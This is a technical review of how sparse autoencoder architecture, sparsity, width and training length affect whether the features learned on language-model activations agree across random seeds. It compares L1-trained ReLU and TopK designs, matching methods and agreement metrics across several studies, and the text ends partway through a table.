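# How architecture, sparsity, width and training length affect the consistency of sparse autoencoders across random seeds

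## Sparse autoencoders and how agreement between two runs is measured

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as sums of a few vectors from a long learned list. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe what each one does. The units of a sparse autoencoder are often easier to describe. For example, one may respond to percent signs after a number, and another to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

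Training starts from random weights, and the result depends on them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, using the same data in the same order. For Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Since Paulo and Belrose (2025) first posted that result as a preprint, other groups have reported much higher agreement, and the main architectures rank in a different order from study to study. The measured agreement depends on what the researchers trained and what they counted as a match.

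### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, read off at one place in the language model. A common place is the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to; another is the output of a layer's feedforward block, or MLP. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, lightly adapted, the autoencoder computes

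$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of one latent (unit). Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives a raw score (the pre-activation), and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the activation of its latent and sums the results to give $\hat{x}$, which should be close to $x$. The full set of decoder columns is the dictionary. A "feature" is a direction that researchers assume exists in the model or its data, and that a latent may or may not capture.

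The width of the autoencoder is its number of latents, $F$, which is normally much larger than $d$. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly use 16,384 latents for the 768-entry vectors of GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019. With so many more latents than dimensions, many combinations of latents reproduce the same $x$ equally well, and requiring that only a few be active narrows the choice.

The L1-trained ReLU autoencoder, which some papers call "standard" or "vanilla", gets its sparsity from the loss. Its $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone, and training minimises

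$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{F} |z_i|,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus the sum of the activations, weighted by a number $\alpha$ that the trainer picks. A calculation with a single latent shows why this penalty switches latents off altogether and does not just turn them all down. Suppose the other latents leave a residual $r$ unexplained, and one more latent, with a decoder vector $e$ of length 1, could add $z e$ to the reconstruction. The loss is then $\lVert r - z e\rVert^2 + \alpha z$. Over non-negative $z$ it has its minimum at $z = r \cdot e - \alpha/2$ if that number is positive, and at zero otherwise. A latent whose direction overlaps the residual by less than $\alpha/2$ therefore stays off.

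The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active, making each too small by $\alpha/2$. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes this shrinkage and corrects for it in its own method by refitting the active coefficients without the penalty. A real encoder only approximates the ideal $z$, because it has just one linear step to find it. Researchers also hold the decoder vectors at length 1 during training, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

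A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, so its main loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the values 3.1, 2.4, 2.3 and 0.2 become 3.1, 2.4, 0 and 0. Choosing $k$ sets the sparsity directly, and nothing in the loss shrinks the activations that remain. But a small change in $x$ can make the activations jump. If it lifts the third value above the second, the second latent drops to zero and the third goes from zero to about 2.4.

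L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. In a TopK autoencoder it equals $k$. In an L1-trained one it depends on $\alpha$, the data and the training, so to compare the two designs at equal sparsity, one has to search for an $\alpha$ that gives the right L0. Gerasimov and colleagues use $k = 64$ in their main runs, so about 0.4% of the dictionary is active on any one token. Reconstruction quality is usually measured by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations.

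### Variants, dead latents and seeds

The consistency studies also use several other designs. A Gated autoencoder splits the encoder into two paths, one that determines whether a latent is active and one that sets its magnitude. It applies the L1 penalty to the first path, which avoids most of the shrinkage in the magnitudes. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, leaves pre-activations above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch, keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across $B$ tokens, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.

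Nested designs train a single dictionary to work at several widths or sparsity levels. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns to reconstruct the input from a short first section of its dictionary alone, and from progressively longer sections up to the full width, which pushes general features towards the front. Hierarchical TopK instead varies the number of active latents. It learns to reconstruct the input fairly well from the few strongest ones, and better from each larger set.

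Dead latents are those that never or almost never activate. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that never reaches the top $k$ receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it cannot recover on its own. Trainers therefore often add an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Dead latents can reduce consistency because their decoder vectors may stay close to their random starting directions, and there is then no reason to expect similar vectors in another run.

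Studies define dead latents differently. Gerasimov and colleagues mark a latent as dead during training once it has not fired for more than 20 consecutive batches. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, count a latent as live only if it fires at least 100 times on 1.31 million held-out tokens. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as live if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1, a test that needs no activations.

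The seed is the random number that sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all hold the data, its order and the hyperparameters constant, so any difference between dictionaries from different seeds comes from initialisation. This design may overstate agreement. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared data order probably makes seeds easier to match, and they did not test whether the agreement they found holds when the data is reshuffled.

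A shared seed can inflate the measured agreement much more. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between adjacent layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think their success likely depended on the shared seed.

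### Pairing the latents of two runs

The order of an autoencoder's latents is arbitrary, so latent 17 in one run has no particular relation to latent 17 in another, and comparing the two autoencoders weight by weight would be pointless. Paulo and Belrose point out that permuting the encoder's rows and rearranging the decoder's columns to match changes the weight matrices but not the function the autoencoder computes. Researchers therefore have to match latents between runs before measuring their similarity. They almost always use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

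One-to-one matching gives every latent in run A its own partner in run B. Among all possible permutations $\pi$ it looks for the one that maximises the total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} \cos\!\left(e_i^{A},\, e_{\pi(i)}^{B}\right),$$

where $e_i^A$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in run A. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this optimum exactly. It is slow, with a running time that grows as the cube of the width. In a blog post, EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, put the cost at 131,000 latents at 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and gave that as the reason for not going wider.

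Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B, even if that latent already has a partner. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. both use this method because it takes far less compute and gives a separate result for each latent. However, it can double count. If run A spreads one feature over three near-identical latents and run B holds it in one, all three count as matched. The result can also depend on the direction of the comparison, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* averages over both directions. For any pair of dictionaries, the nearest-neighbour mean is at least as high as the one-to-one mean, because a latent's one-to-one partner cannot be more similar to it than its nearest neighbour is.

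Two studies compared both methods on their own runs and found almost no difference. Paulo and Belrose report that the fraction of shared features stayed essentially the same when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours. The great majority of latents had the same cosine either way, and those that scored higher under nearest neighbours were matched to a latent that already had a partner. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents matched by each method and got an intersection over union of 0.978 ± 0.001, meaning that about 98% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both. This agreement makes sense if a dictionary contains few near-duplicates, which Lim and colleagues found to be rare in their runs. The methods might differ more on a highly redundant dictionary.

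### Shared fraction, PW-MCC and reappearance probability

The shared fraction is the share of latents that have a close enough counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose define "close enough" strictly. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, which gives two assignments, $\pi_{\text{enc}}$ and $\pi_{\text{dec}}$. A latent counts as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. With $w_i$ for the encoder vector of latent $i$,

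$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \mathbf{1}\left\{\pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = \pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = j,\ \ \cos(w_i^{A}, w_j^{B}) \ge 0.7,\ \ \cos(e_i^{A}, e_j^{B}) \ge 0.7 \right\},$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if all the conditions hold and zero if any fails.

EleutherAI chose the 0.7 cutoff by looking at the data. Its main pair of autoencoders had 32,768 latents each and was trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The matched cosines formed two clusters, a high one for latents with a real counterpart in the other run and a low one for leftovers that the algorithm had paired together. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents whose two assignments agreed and 0.33 for those whose assignments disagreed. EleutherAI's post explains that a cutoff of 0.7 excludes more than 99% of the latents whose assignments disagree.

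Under this definition, Paulo and Belrose count 42% of the latents in that pair as shared. The blog post gives 53% for a pair of the same width, on the same layer and with the same 8 billion training tokens. The definition is worded the same way in both places, so the wording does not explain the difference.

Other papers count more loosely. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. compare only decoder vectors, with the same threshold of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports both a "fraction paired", which requires only a nearest neighbour above 0.7, and the stricter number, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree. For the same two dictionaries, the stricter number can only be equal or lower, so shared fractions from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

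A measure without any threshold comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is the mean absolute cosine of the decoder vectors after the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left|\cos\!\left(e_i^{A},\, e_{\pi(i)}^{B}\right)\right|.$$

A PW-MCC of 1 means that the two dictionaries are the same up to order, scale and sign. The measure ignores sign because Song and colleagues took it from independent component analysis, an older field. This fits sparse autoencoders a little awkwardly, since activations in the usual designs are never negative. Two latents with opposite decoder directions therefore change the reconstruction in opposite ways, but PW-MCC treats them as a perfect match.

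Song and colleagues use MCC for the mean matched cosine. Choi and colleagues call that quantity "decoder cosine similarity" and use MCC for the correlation between the activations of matched latents, so MCC values from the two papers measure different properties.

Two runs could also agree on a wrong dictionary. Results on synthetic data, where the researcher knows the true dictionary, give some reassurance. Across the methods and settings Choi and colleagues tried on such data, decoder similarity between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true vectors. Song and colleagues also found that PW-MCC tracked the match to the true dictionary as training went on.

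Both the shared fraction and PW-MCC describe a pair of dictionaries. Reappearance probability, which Gerasimov and colleagues introduced, describes a single latent. They train $N + 1$ autoencoders that differ only in seed, pick one as the anchor (run 0), and count in how many of the other $N$ a given anchor latent has a counterpart:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_{j}\, \cos\!\left(e_i^{(0)},\, e_j^{(s)}\right) \ge \theta \right\}, \qquad \theta = 0.7.$$

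Their main experiment has 96 runs, so each latent is compared with 95 other runs. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a counterpart in at least 91 of those runs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a counterpart in at most 4. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents equals the decoder-only, nearest-neighbour shared fraction averaged over the 95 pairs. In the main experiment, it is about 0.75.

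That average could arise if every latent reappeared three times out of four, or if three quarters of the latents always reappeared and the rest never did. Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern much closer to the second case, in which many latents recur in almost every run, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and few fall in between. Detecting this pattern requires more than two seeds.

Three seeds give only a rough measure of how often a latent reappears. Lim and colleagues call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it has a match in neither. A latent that reappears in 70% of runs would count as stable about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), even though 0.7 is far below 0.95. "Stable" therefore means something weaker in their paper than in that of Gerasimov and colleagues, although both use the same matching rule and threshold. Lim and colleagues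 repeated one setting with five seeds, and their main finding, that easily computed statistics from a single run predict which latents are stable, still held.

### The same average from two different pairs

An invented example with two pairs of dictionaries, each dictionary having 100 latents, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In pair A, 80 latents match at a cosine of 0.95, and the other 20 are dead and match at 0.10. In pair B, no latents are dead, and all 100 match at 0.78. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder vectors have the same cosines and the same partners.

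| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cosines | 80 at 0.95, 20 at 0.10 | 100 at 0.78 |
| PW-MCC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Shared fraction at threshold 0.7 | 80% | 100% |
| Shared fraction at threshold 0.8 | 80% | 0% |
| PW-MCC over live latents only | 0.95 | 0.78 |

PW-MCC is 0.78 for both pairs, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78 for A. The shared fraction differs between them, but B scores higher at one threshold and A scores much higher at the other. Leaving out the dead latents favours A again. Someone who wants to reuse explanations of latents from one run in the next would probably choose A, because four in five of its latents are within about 18 degrees of their direction in the first run, while every latent in B is about 39 degrees away.

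Real pairs look more like A, judging from the two clumps that Paulo and Belrose saw, so the reversal between thresholds is possible but need not happen in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several architectures, stricter matching lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share, but the order of the architectures stayed the same. Still, a reader who has only one number cannot know whether another threshold would reverse the order. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks trained to solve differential equations, addresses this by reporting the mean and median matched cosine together with the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

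Including or excluding dead latents can change a result as much as the choice of threshold does. In one configuration of Lim and colleagues, where most of the dictionary was dead, 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of live ones. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the whole trained dictionary and the second describes only the part in use.

### What chance alone would give

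Two dictionaries with nothing in common would still not score zero, because every latent gets to pick the best of many candidates. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ it follows a bell curve closely. The largest of $F$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best match among $F$ random directions therefore has a cosine of about

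$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

For $F$ = 16,384 and $d$ = 768, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the typical value of about 0.14. Width has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, and 131,072 latents would raise the figure only to 0.18. The number of dimensions matters more. With the 4,096-entry vectors of Llama 3 8B, the same 131,072 latents give about 0.08. Taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, doubles the number of candidates and adds less than 0.01 in the 768-dimensional case. In 768 dimensions, a threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above the mean, so accidental matches between random directions do not contribute to the shared fractions from models of this size.

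The poorly matched latents in Paulo and Belrose, however, have an average similarity of 0.33, about twice what random directions would give. This may be partly because decoder vectors are not spread evenly over the space. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that their unstable latents effectively occupy about 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, and their stable latents about 80%. Using 60% of 768 dimensions in the formula raises the chance level to roughly 0.2, still far below 0.7.

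Lim and colleagues tested the 0.7 threshold on 512-dimensional vectors by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries, which keeps its internal angles but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair had a cosine above 0.7. They also checked whether latents with similar decoder vectors respond to the same text. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. This is good evidence that a cosine above 0.7 identifies the same feature rather than a neighbouring one, although, as they note, it does not show that the two latents play the same causal role in the model.

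The approximation is inaccurate when there are very few dimensions, and chance matches are much closer there. For 100 random directions in a plane, it gives a cosine of 2.1, which is impossible. The direction nearest a given vector is usually within a degree or two of it, at a cosine above 0.99. This matters for experiments on toy data, such as a synthetic test by Song and colleagues that uses 16 features in 8 dimensions. With 16 random directions in that space, the best match for a given vector typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68. Even after one-to-one matching, two unrelated dictionaries would score a PW-MCC of around 0.6, by a rough calculation.

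## The case that L1-trained autoencoders are more consistent

The first reports of high agreement between seeds came from L1-trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2, and the first report of low agreement came from TopK autoencoders. Two groups have since trained both designs on GPT-2 and found the L1-trained ones more consistent. Other studies found TopK autoencoders more consistent.

### High overlap in the first GPT-2 autoencoders

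Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, wanted a better training loss and compared seeds only as a check. Their baseline was an L1-trained ReLU autoencoder on GPT-2's residual stream just before layer 6, with an L0 of 69. About 26,000 of its 46,080 latents were still alive after some 410 million training tokens. Using nearest-neighbour matching of decoder vectors, they concluded that two runs learn similar features, but they showed the similarities only in a plot and gave no percentage. The seed also determined which text the autoencoder saw, so the two runs would be expected to differ more than runs in later studies that used the same data for every seed.

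The 94% figure comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which had circulated as an anonymous conference submission since 2024. They mainly studied how dictionaries of different widths relate. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, an L0 between 35 and 44, and 300 million tokens each. When they compared autoencoders of the same width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7. They do not say how the autoencoders of the same width differed, or which widths the 94% covers. Later papers take the difference to be the seed, which is the natural reading because Leask and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters for all their GPT-2 runs.

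They based the 0.7 cutoff on how latents affect reconstruction. They added latents from a 1,536-latent autoencoder, one at a time, to a 768-latent one. Latents with no counterpart above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error, and latents with a closer counterpart tended to increase it, because the smaller dictionary already contained that information. If the cutoff also holds between dictionaries of equal width, 94% of the latents in one run would have added little to the other.

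Paulo and Belrose cite both papers for an overlap above 90% and suggest that their own figure was much lower because the earlier dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is a weak explanation for these two papers. Paulo and Belrose's main runs had 32,768 latents, while the dictionary of Braun and colleagues started out with more than that, and the widest of Leask and colleagues had three times as many. Training length doesn't explain the gap either, because the earlier runs were much shorter, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raises overlap. The matching rule probably accounts for some of the gap, since Leask and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and let several latents share a partner. The language model and the layer also differed. Measuring how much the sparsity mechanism contributes requires training both designs on the same activations.

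### How far TopK runs diverge

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The first two runs shared 42% of their latents. Each run used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, in batches of 32 sequences, for roughly 120,000 training steps.

After that first pair, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more seeds, matched all 36 pairs, and found that about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only about 1% would have no counterpart (0.58 to the eighth power). So the latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, and a large group hardly recurs at all. Paulo and Belrose also fitted power laws to the share of unmatched latents as they added seeds, and one that levels off above zero fitted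 much better than one that falls to zero. EleutherAI's blog post had reached the same 35% with only three runs, the first two of which overlapped more than Paulo and Belrose's first pair.

The latents without counterparts are often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activates it, then tested whether the model could use the explanation to tell activating from non-activating passages. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 (guessing would give 0.5), but the latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and an unrelated meaning. On average, latents found in more runs had better explanations. They also tended to fire more often, although some latents without a counterpart fired more often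 than those found in every run. Overlap was almost the same across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last layer.

Gerasimov and colleagues (June 2026) used many more seeds than Paulo and Belrose. Their 96 main runs are TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each trained on 1 billion tokens of web text. They report that 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% unstable. These results are more favorable to TopK than Paulo and Belrose's, but the matching rule is looser, and the two groups studied different models and different parts of them.

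In that setting, the unstable latents matter less than the stable ones. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four random unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word prediction far less. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often describe spelling, for example "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents. Explanations of stable latents more often mention phrases and grammatical roles.

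The unstable latents of different runs also seem to cover the same region of activation space, but with different sets of vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable decoder vectors captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable vectors as the second run's own main directions did.

A control experiment repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. The agreement between runs on the real model therefore comes from structure that GPT-2 learned, not just from the autoencoder's training procedure.

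### The two designs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK, Gated and standard L1-trained ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2, using OpenWebText. Both designs with an L1 loss had more overlap between seeds than TopK. They show the result in a graph and describe its direction in the text, but give no percentages there. According to the abstract, TopK remained more dependent on the seed "even when controlling for the level of sparsity", but they don't explain in the methods section or the caption how they controlled for it. They could have searched for penalties that give the same L0 as TopK, or compared whole curves of overlap against L0, and one of these checks would be stronger than the other. The experiment is good evidence that the L1-trained designs are more consistent than TopK, but poor evidence of how much more.

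Gated autoencoders avoid most of the shrinkage that ordinary L1 training causes, but they still have high overlap across seeds. This suggests that shrinkage isn't necessary for consistency.

Gerasimov and colleagues give numbers, all for GPT-2 layer 7 and 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-trained ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1-trained ReLU | 91 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
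| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At an L0 just above 60, the L1-trained dictionary has about 50 unstable latents and the TopK dictionary has about 1,600. A small mismatch in sparsity cannot explain this gap. Consistency falls in both designs as L0 rises, but the L1-trained autoencoder at an L0 of 91 still has more stable latents and far fewer unstable ones than TopK at an L0 of 32. The choice of threshold does not explain the gap either, since the L1-trained design was the most consistent at every cosine cutoff tested. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK at a similar L0.

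The paper reports 96 runs for the main TopK setting and 21 per layer for a comparison of GPT-2's layers, but gives no number for the L1-trained, JumpReLU or other variants. A latent needs a counterpart in 95% of the other runs to count as stable, which is easier to reach by luck when there are fewer runs. A latent that truly recurs in 90% of runs would pass about 39% of the time when compared with 20 other runs, and about 3% when compared with 95. If the L1-trained autoencoders had fewer runs than the TopK ones, the 81.0% would somewhat overstate their consistency.

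An effect of this kind may be present in the published figures. The comparison of designs lists TopK at 52.2% stable and 9.8% unstable, while another table in the paper, for the same model, layer and width, lists it at 44.7% and 8.0%. Using fewer runs in the comparison of designs would make both groups larger, although the paper does not explain the difference. A shift of seven or eight points would still leave most of the 29-point gap between L1 and TopK. A shortage of runs is a less plausible explanation for L1's smaller unstable share, because a latent that never recurs will have no counterpart however few runs there are.

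The two comparisons together are fairly strong evidence about GPT-2, because separate groups using different training text and different matching rules found the same ranking. However, neither group reports an L1-trained autoencoder on any other model, and the numbers with a stated L0 come from a single layer.

### Why a hard limit on active latents might matter

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that seed dependence comes mainly from the hard limit of $k$ active latents. Their evidence is that TopK and BatchTopK have almost identical results. BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active latents in a batch, so the comparison rules out forcing the same number on every token as the problem. That the hard limit itself is responsible remains a conjecture, because L1 training differs from TopK in several ways at once: it lets the total vary, it penalises large activations, and its activations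 change smoothly as the input changes.

Two rows of the table show that the limit alone cannot explain the instability. HierarchicalTopK also has a hard limit, but it trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and only 2.8% of its latents are unstable. Within plain TopK, more latents are stable when the limit is stricter, though one might expect fewer if the limit itself caused the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret both results as signs that extra constraints leave the autoencoder with fewer equally good solutions.

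In 2025, Paulo and Belrose attributed seed dependence to the nonconvexity of the loss, which means that training can settle in many different local optima. This is also true of L1-trained autoencoders, so it does not explain why TopK is less consistent. In the version published in 2026, they added that TopK's activation function is discontinuous, which "may exacerbate" the problem, but they did not test this. The JumpReLU results count partly against it, because JumpReLU activations also jump, from zero to the threshold, but its unstable share was about a third of TopK's at a similar L0. EleutherAI had speculated in its post that L1-trained autoencoders agree more because they "optimize less aggressively" for sparsity. If that means they use more latents per input, the results in the table contradict it, since the L1-trained autoencoder was more consistent at an L0 of 62 than TopK was at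 64.

Another possible mechanism, which neither group tested, is that L1 training penalizes every unit of activation, while TopK lets $k$ latents be active without penalty. Suppose, for example, that two features point in directions 40 degrees apart, and each input contains one of them at strength 1. In run P, one latent lies exactly on each feature. In run Q, each latent is rotated 50 degrees outward from its feature, so the two latents are 140 degrees apart.

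Run Q can still reproduce each feature perfectly as a positive sum of its two latents. With $k = 2$, both runs have zero error, so training would not move a TopK autoencoder away from Q. An L1 penalty would be lower for P, because the activations add up to 1 in P and to about 2.75 in Q. The cosine between a latent in P and its nearest counterpart in Q is 0.64, so the two runs would share no latents at the usual threshold. With $k = 1$, run Q could no longer reproduce either feature, so P would have the lower error under TopK as well.

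This would fit the findings that a smaller $k$ makes TopK more consistent and that unstable latents from different runs span the same subspace. It would also fit JumpReLU's position between the other two designs in consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an L1-style penalty partly explains JumpReLU's stability, while Leask and colleagues describe the usual JumpReLU penalty as one on the number of active latents. Either kind of penalty raises the loss when latents are active, and TopK has no such penalty.

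Gerasimov and colleagues came close to testing this idea in a synthetic experiment. They built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 crowded into a single plane, and trained TopK autoencoders on it from several seeds. The latents for the 80 features recurred in almost every run, but those for the 20 crowded features recurred only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. So crowding is enough to produce seed dependence in a TopK autoencoder. They did not test L1-trained autoencoders on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show whether an L1 penalty would have led to the same 20 directions each time.

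TopK's hard limit on active latents does not always produce a large group of unstable latents. At layer 18 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the latents in a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents were unstable, about the same share as in the L1-trained autoencoders on GPT-2. On GPT-2, the unstable share at that width fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. The activations an autoencoder is trained on therefore seem to matter as much as its design.

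An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee agreement either. Braun and colleagues also trained autoencoders with the same ReLU encoder and the same kind of L1 penalty to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities instead of reconstructing the activations. Autoencoders trained this way from two different seeds learned quite different features. When they added a term for reconstructing the activations of later layers, the features agreed across seeds again. Apparently, many different dictionaries can produce the same GPT-2 output, and the L1 penalty alone was not enough to determine which one an autoencoder learned.

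## The case that TopK autoencoders are more consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite ranking of the two designs. On both language models they studied, TopK autoencoders agreed across seeds better than six other designs, and L1-trained ReLU autoencoders came last. The paper is the conference version of the 2025 preprint that introduced PW-MCC. It also gives a theoretical reason to expect TopK to be consistent and reports a synthetic experiment in which the true dictionary is known.

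### Results on Pythia and Gemma

The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where activation vectors have 768 entries. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 steps. Each setting was run with three seeds, and the reported PW-MCC is the average over the three pairs of dictionaries.

For each design, Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the comparison shows each design at its most consistent within the range tried. The best TopK autoencoder, at $k = 20$, scored 0.818, while the best L1-trained one, at a penalty weight of 0.06, scored 0.474.

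They repeated the comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and the same number of tokens. One-to-one matching takes a lot of computation at that width, so they used only two seeds. TopK scored 0.790 at $k = 80$, and L1 scored 0.572 at a penalty weight of 0.03.

On Pythia, the best-scoring settings for both designs are at the sparsest end of the ranges tested (20 to 640 for $k$ and 0.012 to 0.06 for the penalty), so either design might have scored higher with even fewer active latents. Song and colleagues also give no L0 for the best L1-trained autoencoder, so its sparsity can't be compared with that of the best TopK one. But on Gemma, the best settings are away from the ends of their ranges, and TopK still leads by 0.22. That result comes from a single pair of runs per design, but PW-MCC averages over all 65,536 latents, and Song and colleagues say that in their experience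 two or three runs are enough for a stable mean.

The training differed from the usual recipes in two ways. The L1-trained autoencoder's penalty multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder vector, which serves the same purpose as holding the lengths at 1. The TopK autoencoder had no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

Few of the TopK autoencoder's latents seem to have died. Song and colleagues grouped the matched TopK latents on Pythia by how often they fire. All but about 120 of the 16,384 latents fall into these bins, which start at one activation per ten million tokens. The 127 latents in the rarest bin had a mean cosine similarity of 0.514 with their partners. The largest group, about 10,000 latents that fire between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, averaged 0.837, and the 33 most frequent averaged 0.964. The L1-trained runs had many more latents that rarely or never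 fired and matched poorly, which lowered their average.

Paulo and Belrose also trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, and only 42% of latents were shared in their first pair of runs. That fraction is not directly comparable to the PW-MCC that Song and colleagues report, because the two measure different things and the two groups used different layers, widths and parts of the model. But 83% of matched pairs in Song and colleagues' TopK runs have a cosine similarity above 0.58, so TopK autoencoders trained on this model do not always have low agreement.

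### Whether matched latents have similar explanations

A high cosine between decoder vectors would be of little use if the two latents responded to different things. Song and colleagues tested whether matched latents from two of their TopK runs respond to similar text. For each latent, they collected the ten passages from 100,000 texts that activated it most strongly and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 describe what the passages had in common. GPT-4.1 then rated the similarity of the two descriptions in each matched pair from 1 to 10. The scores below are averages over 20 pairs from each bin.

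| Cosine of the matched pair | Share of all pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.2% | 1.71 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 1.9% | 2.19 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 6.0% | 3.27 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 8.7% | 4.12 |
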